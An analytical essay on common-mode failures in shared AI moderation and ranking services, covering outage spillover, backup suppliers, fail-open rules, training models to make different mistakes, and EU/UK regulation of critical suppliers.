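Reducing a function gradually is much better than switching it off. *HiLO* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Bing search engine can reduce calls to an expensive ranking model by up to 29% by sending it fewer versions of each query and fewer documents. Skipping the model entirely would cause a far greater loss in search quality than the level Bing classes as severe.

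Platforms that rent their models would have less choice, because the vendor would decide whose requests to serve. They might find replacements more easily now than a year or two ago. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in late 2026, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes companies with spare capacity. A surplus can cover the loss of a few data centers, but it would run out quickly if many large customers lost theirs in the same week.

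### When users move to the services that still work

People who lose one service try others, which can overload them. If the failed services normally carry a fraction f of all use, and a fraction m of that use moves, the load on the survivors rises by

mf / (1 − f)

Suppose the services still running after a failure can handle 20% more use than normal. If the failed services carried a fifth of all use, the remaining ones could absorb 80% of the displaced use. That share falls to 20% if the failed services carried half of all use, and to 5% if they carried four fifths. If a remaining service overloads and crashes, its users also turn to the others, which makes another crash more likely.

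During the Facebook outage of 2021, the platforms that stayed up mostly coped with the extra users. Telegram, which had reported more than 500 million users, gained over 70 million that day, according to TechSpot. It apologized for being slow, but told Massie (2021), in *Telegram slows down*, that only "a handful of users" had problems. Silicon Republic reports that Signal gained millions of users and that some people's contacts failed to appear.

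Some of the extra load came from software. Martinho and Zejnilovic explain in *What happened on the Internet during the Facebook outage* that apps that could not find Facebook kept asking for its address, which raised the load on Cloudflare's address service. Cloudflare still answered most requests at its usual speed, but websites with Facebook's buttons or comments took about one and a half times as long to load.

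Other people tried censorship-evasion tools, which could not reach servers that were offline. One such tool, Psiphon, gained 1.75 million daily users during the outage, many of them in countries that had blocked social media before, according to Psiphon (2021). In Cuba, its use rose from 70,000 people to over 300,000.

A rush to the AI services still running could go worse than a rush to messaging apps, because each answer takes far more computing than relaying a text message. Moderation would also suffer, because spam filters often judge an account by its past behaviour, and millions of new accounts would have none.

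### What could make a failure catastrophic

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes judging whether a failure is catastrophic by how bad information affects coordination and response, since unreliable emergency communication can obstruct the response to a pandemic, a military crisis or a breakdown of infrastructure. The number of harmful posts is a poor measure, because a few thousand false evacuation orders during a flood could lead to deaths, while 300,000 extra pieces of spam on an ordinary day would matter little.

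If failures happen at random, one seems unlikely to coincide with an important event. With two six-hour outages a year, the chance that either overlaps a given election day is about 0.7%. With one silent two-week fault a year, the chance is about 4%. Silent faults are more likely to coincide with important events because they last longer.

But failures and crises often have the same cause. The drones that damaged Amazon's data centres were part of a war, and a winter storm cut the power to TikTok's servers. Crises also increase demand. In early 2020, when people began to stay at home because of Covid-19, traffic on Facebook rose well above the company's forecasts, as Meza and colleagues show. The estimates that assume failures happen at random times are therefore too low for wars and disasters.

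An attacker could choose when a failure happens. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with requests until it stops responding. Such an attack on a widely used AI interface could disrupt public infrastructure that depends on the interface. An attacker who knew that a shared filter was about to fail open could also prepare posts in advance. If harmful posts tripled during the six hours, readers could see 1.5 million of them instead of the usual 200,000.

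The full report that followed, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), treats single points of failure as a systemic risk. It argues that a few general-purpose models now support finance, healthcare and other critical sectors, so one flaw could cause failures in several industries at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies the argument to British finance and points out that no single firm can fully observe how far its failures would coincide with those of other firms.

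These works make a good case that the exposure exists, but they don't show how much damage would follow. The 2025 report says there is no established method for modelling it. Their examples come mostly from banks and hospitals, where a wrong or missing answer can do direct harm. When a social network fails, the harm is usually indirect and comes from people believing false things or missing information.

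Research on epistemic security deals with that second step. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines the term as a society's collective ability to produce and use reliable information. The report is based on workshops in which 30 experts worked through four imagined crises, including a bank run driven by false reports and a foreign power using its control of digital infrastructure as leverage. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) compares the bank run with a real case from 2019, when rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from the solvent Metro Bank.

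Seger's other example is the violence that followed an attack in the English town of Southport in 2024. Official information came late, and false stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. The platforms were working, so the case shows how dangerous an information gap can be, but not that an outage would create one. An outage stops rumours as well as corrections. A filter that fails and lets everything through, or an unnoticed fault that removes posts from official sources, might be worse than a complete outage.

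*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) argues that societies need more epistemic security than they used to because the crises they face demand more of it. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) This argument does not depend on epistemic security getting worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, considers the UK poorly prepared, with responsibility split between bodies whose duties overlap or are unclear.

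Harm could also build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes sudden catastrophes from ones that accumulate from smaller harms, and puts the loss of shared ways to check facts in the second group. Repeated silent faults could contribute to that loss if people stopped trusting any platform's explanation. This is hard to test because many other things also reduce trust.

### Reasons to expect something smaller

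Companies usually repair obvious failures within hours. Cloudflare had most traffic flowing about three hours after its bad file went out, and Bing's search returned in five. Engineers would probably fix a crashed filter about as quickly, but a silent fault could last longer because they would have to notice it first. Repairs within hours are also unlikely if the buildings that house the computers are bombed.

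The largest platforms also run most of their own rankers and filters, so most people's main feeds would keep working if a moderation vendor failed. The failure would affect many small platforms, but far fewer people than a failure at the largest ones. A fault in a cloud or network that large and small platforms share could disrupt both.

Older models offer further protection. *CascadeRec* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which a simpler model ranks the items first and a language model then improves the order of some lists. If the language model fails or takes too long, the user gets the best earlier ranking. This works only if the platform still maintains the older model and doesn't run it on the machines that failed.

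People have other ways to get news. During the Facebook outage, Martinho and Zejnilovic saw more lookups for the sites of the BBC, CNN and several newspapers. News sites can depend on the same cloud or content delivery companies as the platforms, but radio and printed newspapers can reach people without a ranking model.

These protections make it unlikely that any of the three failures would be catastrophic by itself. The greatest danger is probably a long loss of computing in a war or disaster that has also damaged phone lines and transmitters. The other serious danger is a silent fault during a crisis, particularly for speakers of a small language, who may have no broadcaster of their own and may get most of their local warnings from posts by relatives and neighbours.

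## Ways to reduce shared failure, and the rules that bear on it

A platform can do a good deal by itself about crashed filters and bad updates. It can do much less about mistakes that several companies' models share. Most of the available measures are ordinary engineering, and each works for some kinds of failure and not for others:

| Measure | Outage | Bad update | Withdrawal | Shared blind spot |
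|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Helps if it runs elsewhere | Helps once someone notices | Helps | Helps a little |
| Small local model | Helps | Helps once someone notices | Helps for a while | No |
| Self-hosted open weights | Helps if the fault is the vendor's | Helps | Helps | No |
| Fixed model version | No | Helps with changes to the model | No | No |
| Gradual rollout | Helps if an update is the cause | Helps | No | No |
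| Constant set of test posts | No | Reveals it | No | Measures it |
| Fail-open or fail-closed rule | Limits the harm | No | Limits the harm | No |

### A second supplier

A backup vendor costs least if it only stands by, but an unused backup may not be ready when the platform needs it. The account's usage limit may be too low, or the cut-off may have been set for an older version of the model. Continuously sending the backup 5% of posts would keep it tested for about a twentieth of the cost of a full second service.

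The platform also has to find out where both vendors run their models. After the overlapping outages of September 2026, it still wasn't clear whether Claude and Grok had failed because of a problem at the same site. Even a backup in another building can be overwhelmed if the first vendor's other customers have all chosen the same backup.

To catch mistakes as well as outages, the platform has to run both filters and decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each filter catches 60% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.4, which is typical of language models from different companies on exam questions. Of every 100,000 posts, 2,000 are harmful:

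| Rule | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1,200 | 980 |
| Remove if either filter flags the post | 1,490 | 1,560 |
| Remove only if both flag it | 910 | 400 |

The second filter can reduce misses or wrongful removals, but under these simple rules reducing one increases the other. To find misses, the second filter has to check every post, whereas to prevent wrongful removals it only has to check the posts that the first one flagged, which are about 2% of the total. A platform that worries mainly about silencing people can therefore add a second filter with little extra processing.

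### Backups on the platform's own machines

A small classifier that runs on the platform's own servers can take over when a vendor fails. It makes more mistakes than the vendor's model, and someone has to keep it up to date. The bigger obstacle may be that its value hardly shows in annual figures. If the main filter is down for 12 hours a year and the backup catches 40% of harmful posts in that time, the share caught over the year rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. A manager looking for savings could easily cut the backup, although those 12 hours might fall during a flood or an election.

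A platform can run an open-weight model on its own machines, either as its main model or as a backup, where a vendor can't shut the model down or update it. The platform then pays for chips that sit partly idle at night and for engineers to maintain the system, which still depends on power, cooling and a network.

A popular open model is also a monoculture, since every unmodified copy has the same blind spots. Spammers can download it and test thousands of wordings in private, whereas the vendor of a closed model might notice someone doing this through its interface.

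### Controlling and checking updates

Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version of a model. This prevents silent retraining like that which changed Perspective API's scores, but the fixed version slowly falls behind new slang and spam, and the vendor will eventually retire it. Customers on a fixed version could also still have been affected by Anthropic's 2025 faults, which were in the software that served the model.

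Gradual rollout limits how many posts a bad update can reach. Suppose a platform with a million posts a day tests a new filter on 1% of them. If the filter normally removes 2% of posts, it will remove about 200 of those 10,000, give or take 14. A fault that wrongly removes one more post in every hundred would raise the count to about 300, which engineers could see on the first day. A fault a tenth as large would take about 18 days to detect. A platform with 10,000 posts a day, also testing on 1% of them, would need about 18 days to detect even the larger fault, so small platforms depend on their vendors to run the trial.

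A vendor can also update its customers one at a time. This does more to prevent common failure than updating 1% of every customer's requests and then the rest, because a fault that early tests miss will reach one platform before the others. The first customer bears more risk and might want a discount, and slow updates give spammers more time.

Silent faults are easier to find if the platform sends the same posts to the filter every day. The results of random checks vary partly because the posts differ, but when the posts stay the same, most changes come from the filter. Suppose the set has 200 posts in each of 20 languages, and the filter normally gives a different result for about 1% of them from one day to the next, or about two posts per language. A fault that deletes one post in twenty in a single language would change the results for about ten more posts in that language. In the earlier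 example, the same fault raised total removals by only 8%.

Running these 4,000 checks daily would cost about $15,000 a year at a cent per post. Labelling the posts would take about 200 hours at three minutes each. The set would gradually go out of date, and it could miss a fault that affects only a few requests or a subject it doesn't cover. A platform can also send the set to a possible second vendor before signing a contract and count the posts that both filters get wrong.

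### Choosing what to do when a filter stops

A platform should decide in advance whether each filter will fail open or fail closed. Let p be the share of posts that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches when it works, h the harm from showing one harmful post, and d the harm from delaying one harmless post. Holding posts until the filter returns is better if

h / d > (1 − p) / (pc)

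With p = 2% and c = 60%, the harm from one bad post must be at least 82 times the harm from delaying a good one. Spam among friends would not meet this test, but images of child abuse clearly would. The threshold can also depend on who is posting. If 30% of posts from day-old accounts are harmful, the threshold for those accounts falls to about 4, so the platform could hold their posts and let established users keep posting.

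As a compromise, a platform can show unchecked posts to the author's followers while keeping them out of recommendations. This limits how far a harmful post can spread, but it would also slow an urgent warning from someone with few followers.

Writing these rules takes little time, but harm is hard to quantify, and delay does much more harm during an emergency than on an ordinary day. Rules can also fail because nobody has tested the software. A program that treats an unfiltered response as a normal one will fail open whatever the policy says, so engineers need to switch the filter off now and then and check how the program responds.

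### Training models to make different mistakes

These measures do little to keep rival platforms from making the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether models can be trained to make different ones. Jon Kleinberg, who also helped prove the theorem about hiring, wrote it with Lee Cohen and Omer Reingold.

In their problem, k firms each need a model that answers yes or no, but there is only one set of training data. The aim is to produce k accurate models that seldom all fail the same person, as if each had learned from separate data. They call the failure they want to avoid the conjunctive error:

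eₖ(x) = 1 if all k models are wrong about x, and 0 otherwise

A method can aim to keep this error low on average across everyone, or to make it unlikely for a particular person x. The average could be low even if every model fails the same few people.

The simplest method is to divide the data among the models. If a model trained on a random sample has a probability q of being wrong about a given input, then k models trained on separate samples are all wrong with probability qᵏ. With q = 20%, three such models all fail 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for three copies of one model. But each model needs enough data to be accurate, so three models need about three times as much data as one.

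Whether the firms can manage with less data depends on why the models fail. Sometimes the sample contains no information about a group. Suppose a dialect appears in one post in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and then every model trained on that sample may misjudge it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 46,000 posts, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 69,000. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove that, in the worst case, keeping the chance of joint failure for one person below γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ). No training method can avoid this, because none can recover information missing from the sample.

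In other cases the data are adequate, and the failure comes from random choices during training, such as the model's starting values. These choices depend on a number called the seed, so training again on the same data with a new seed can give a model that gets x right.

Their main theorem shows when this works. It concerns methods that are replicable at each point: with the seed held constant, training on two different samples gives the same answer about x with probability at least 1 − ρ. It seems odd that a method designed for consistency could produce variety, but the proof is short:

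1. Each seed has a usual answer about x, the one it gives on most samples.
2. A seed whose usual answer is wrong errs on at least half of all samples. Since the average error is q, at most a fraction 2q of seeds can be like this.
3. On most samples, few seeds depart from their usual answer. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the sample is one on which at most a fraction √ρ of them do.
4. On such a sample, each new seed gives a wrong answer with probability at most 2q + √ρ, so k independent seeds are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

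If q = 10% and ρ = 0.01, three models all fail with probability at most 0.3³, or 2.7%, on a good sample. But up to a tenth of samples may be bad, and all three models could fail on those, so the guarantee over all samples is no better than the 10% error of a single model. With ρ = 0.0001, the bound over all samples falls to about 2%, but a method that replicable needs far more data, because the amount required grows at least roughly as 1/ρ². Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold conclude that dividing a larger dataset is better unless someone needs replicability for another reason.

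Splitting the training data between models can be worthwhile even when the total amount of data is fixed. If the set of rules the models choose from includes one that is always right, two models trained on separate halves of the data fail together at a rate of order d/n, where n is the total amount of data and d measures the complexity of the set of rules. A single model trained on all the data can have an error rate of order (d/n) log(n/d). If n/d is 1,000, the logarithm is about 7, so the gain could be considerable, although the formulas leave out constant factors.

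Moderation doesn't fit that condition well, because people disagree about what is harmful and no rule matches all the labels. Without that condition, the theory's guarantee is much weaker. Two models trained on separate data, with an average error of 10%, could both fail on anywhere from 1% to 10% of posts.

A shared backbone can undo much of the benefit. Suppose one backbone in ten can't process a certain dialect and the other nine handle it perfectly. Three platforms that each pick a backbone at random will all fail a speaker of that dialect one time in 1,000, but if they share one randomly picked backbone, they will all fail one time in ten. Repeating only the fine-tuning will not generally fix this kind of failure.

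The results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't test them on real filters. They suggest that a moderation vendor could try training several versions of its filter on separate parts of its data and giving different versions to different customers. Each version would probably be a little less accurate than one trained on all the data. Customers might therefore all ask for the best model, since no platform gains much if its filter fails different people than its rivals' filters do.

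### What EU law requires

The European Union has two laws that deal with "systemic risk" from platforms and AI models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares the two laws with each other and with the rules for banks.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have to assess and reduce four groups of risks:

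- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression and protection from discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health and children, and gender-based violence

A filter that wrongly removed half the posts in one language would fit the second group, and one that failed during an election would fit the third. But each platform assesses only its own service. If five platforms each accept a 1% daily chance of failure, none has to find out whether the others use the same vendor. A shared vendor could make a joint failure millions of times more likely. The duties also don't apply to many of the platforms most likely to rent a filter, such as Bluesky, which has fewer than 45 million users worldwide.

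The AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a moderation classifier with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate, well under the threshold, even if every platform in Europe used the classifier.

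To meet the legal definition of systemic risk, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to the products built on those models. A bad update that reached a thousand services would easily meet the third condition. The first is harder to meet, because any model can crash or get worse. Hacker and colleagues think the law is best read as covering risks that advanced models make markedly greater, even if older models have them too. On that reading, critics could argue that a developer's faults do more damage because more services depend on it, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

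The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, names four risks for special attention: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Common failure is not one of the four, but developers also have to look for other systemic risks and could include it among those.

When a very large platform builds a model into its own service, as X does with Grok, an explanatory note in the AI Act says that managing risks under the Digital Services Act should normally be enough. This makes sense only if the platform's assessment covers the risks the model adds. A classifier that a small platform rents may fall outside the duties in both acts.

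Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to stop tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. Their framework includes the failure of one model that many services use, and failures that several models share. They accept that lawmakers may want to limit who has to comply, for example to spare small companies, but think the law should state such limits separately from its definition of risk. Other scholars they cite worry that the concept of systemic risk is already too vague and gives officials and companies too much room to decide what it means. Broadening it could make that problem worse.

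### How financial regulators oversee shared suppliers

Banks also rent computing from a few companies, and their regulators can now deal with some of those companies directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts.
2. Three EU authorities, for banking, markets, and insurance and pensions, collect the registers.
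3. They decide which suppliers are critical. The criteria include how many firms rely on a supplier, how easily they could replace it, and how much damage a disruption would do, according to PwC Legal.
4. One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

The first list of critical suppliers under DORA appeared in November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and data-centre operators such as Equinix. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies too, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators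 consider direct AI supervision* (2026) links this possible expansion to the financial industry's growing dependence on outside technology.

Britain has a similar system. On 13 July 2026 the Treasury's first designations of "critical third parties" took effect, for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The reason is close to the definition of a common-cause failure: many firms use these suppliers, so a disruption could hit several firms or markets at the same time, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) puts it. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority.)

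The four companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Regulators can require them to rehearse failures, assess their own resilience, and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected customers. Regulators can also order reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. None of the first four companies designated is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

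These systems are too new to show whether they prevent failures, but they have already produced information that platforms lack. The first annual report under DORA attributes about a third of technology failures to outside suppliers, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Regulators and risk managers see dependence on a few technology companies as an obstacle to resilience, and EU clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, are under pressure to use more cloud vendors (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*).

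Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over American cloud providers could be weak, even though the EU list names some European subsidiaries. If the decisions that cause an outage are made in the United States, European overseers may find it hard to change them.

Platforms already benefit a little from financial oversight of suppliers, because they use some of the same clouds as banks. If Amazon made a data centre more reliable for banks, Snapchat's servers there might become more reliable too. But British oversight focuses on services that matter to the financial system and does not cover the rest of a supplier's business, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. A moderation vendor with no bank customers would not be covered.

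Applying the same approach to platforms would require them to keep registers of their model vendors, clouds and data centres, and some authority to collect and compare those registers. Lawmakers would also need a test for which suppliers are critical. Finance has an accepted goal, financial stability, but public information has no equally clear measure. One possible measure is the share of a country's posts or searches that would lose their filter, ranking or answers if a supplier failed.

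The authority would also need powers over vendors, including foreign ones, and limits on those powers. Inspecting a bank's cloud provider gives a regulator little influence over what people say, but a regulator that can inspect a moderation vendor might be tempted to press it to remove certain opinions. The law would therefore have to restrict the regulator to reliability, testing and incident reports. Even this would not fully separate its work from judgments about content, because testing for wrongful removals requires deciding which removals are wrong.

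Platforms would need to stay responsible for their own choices, as British financial firms do. Otherwise they might take a vendor's designation to be a guarantee and stop paying for backups.

### Making shared sites visible

A register could help even without the rest of the system, because a joint failure is often invisible to each company that depends on it. Suppose four platforms use these suppliers:

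| Platform | Filter | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | Vendor 1 | Site X |
| B | Vendor 2 | Site X |
| C | Vendor 1 | Site Y |
| D | Its own | Site X |

A fire at Site X would stop the filters of A, B and D, even though the three use different models. A bad update from Vendor 1 would affect A and C, which use different sites. Each platform knows only its own row, so someone with the whole table has to find these links.

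The register would probably have to be confidential, because a public one would also help attackers. Users then couldn't check whether a second app is a real backup. A regulator could instead publish summary figures, such as the largest share of posts that depend on any one site.

The information would also be hard to keep up to date, because AI companies can move work between sites within hours. A register that lists every site a vendor might use would be easier to maintain but less informative. Disclosure also helps only if someone acts on it, and a platform that learns it shares a site with its backup may be unable to find an alternative when chips are scarce.

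An article on the economics site ProMarket suggests treating cloud companies more like phone companies, which telecommunications law requires to maintain backup power, offer customers backup options and report outages. According to the article, phone companies are easy to regulate because each step of their service can be identified and controlled. AI services would probably be harder to regulate, since a model can get worse without any part of the system stopping.

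### Competition and interoperability

People want governments to act for different reasons. CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder* reports that after two big outages, public interest groups asked for a federal investigation of market concentration, while engineers worried about single points of failure. The public interest groups tend to favour antitrust law, which can block mergers, punish abuses of market power and sometimes break up companies.

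After the outages of November 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026) that the internet will become resilient only if antitrust law and interoperability requirements reduce its reliance on a few cloud companies. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also criticizes concentrated and unregulated control of the cloud. It cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update from a security company crashed Windows computers around the world. That example supports releasing updates gradually at least as well as it supports breaking up cloud companies, since customers with different cloud providers ran the same security software.

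Guggenberger (2023), in *Moderating Monopolies*, applies the argument to speech. Any moderator makes mistakes, but when a few companies control most online discussion, each mistake affects more people and users have nowhere else to go. Guggenberger proposes three remedies:

- Platforms would have to open their APIs, so that people on different services could communicate with each other.
- Lawmakers would weaken the legal tools that platforms use to keep other companies' software out, such as computer fraud law and terms of service.
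- Antitrust law would protect democratic debate as well as consumers, and could act against a monopoly that had not misbehaved.

The first remedy would directly reduce the harm from some outages. If Facebook users could exchange posts with people on other networks, someone whose app failed could open another and still reach friends there. At present, a backup app is of little use if nobody you know is on it. But connected platforms would also pass spam to each other, and a small network that suddenly received posts from Facebook would need a much better filter, which it would probably rent.

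The main weakness of relying on competition to prevent common failure is that competing platforms can still depend on the same vendor. Suppose a law splits one platform with 100 million users into five equal ones. If each builds its own filter, a crash affects 20 million people, but if all five rent from the same vendor, a crash still affects all 100 million. Smaller companies have less money to build their own models, so breaking up platforms could increase their reliance on shared vendors and clouds. Breaking up vendors and clouds would help more, but rivals can still train on the same data or rent space in the same building.

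Current law makes even the first step difficult. As Guggenberger explains, American courts generally require proof of harmful conduct, and size alone isn't illegal. According to the ProMarket article, a court can also find a monopoly and still refuse to break it up, as happened in the Google Search case. Antitrust law punishes abuse and does not require anyone to keep a service running. Guggenberger calls the case for more pluralism "cautious" and doesn't expect pluralism to cure every problem online.

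*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) lists investigations of the cloud market in the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Japan, and says that the market's problems are now well understood. The EU may act first. As of October 2026, it planned to name Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026). The Act's rules can make it easier for customers to move their data, which would lower the cost of using a second supplier, but they don't require any customer to have one.

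### Public and community models

A public body or a non-profit could maintain a moderation model for anyone to use. It could keep old versions available, publish test results for small languages, and promise several years' notice before shutting the model down. Commercial vendors have little reason to do these things for users who don't pay, as Perspective API's users found.

A community project can still depend on a large company's machines. Tech Policy Press' *Amazon Cloud Outage Reveals Democratic Deficit in Relying on Big Tech* cites Signal, which is run by a non-profit and publishes its code, but went down when Amazon's cloud did. It argues that such projects have moved their vulnerability "one layer down". A downloadable model avoids this better than a hosted service because each platform can choose where to run its copy. However, many small platforms would choose the same few clouds.

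Funding is another difficulty, because someone has to pay for the initial training and then, every year, for new examples, testing and repairs. A project that depends on donations from technology companies could lose its funding when their priorities change. Government money might be steadier, but users could reasonably worry about a state-funded filter, even if its code and weights were public. A government that dislikes a protest movement could suppress its posts without banning them, by influencing the examples that teach the model what counts as incitement.

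A free public model that worked well would also attract many users, and so could create the monoculture it was supposed to prevent. Its managers could reduce that risk by releasing several versions trained on separate data, preferably with different backbones. This would cost more than releasing one version, but a public project is better placed than a single platform to pay for variety, because its purpose is to serve all the platforms' users.
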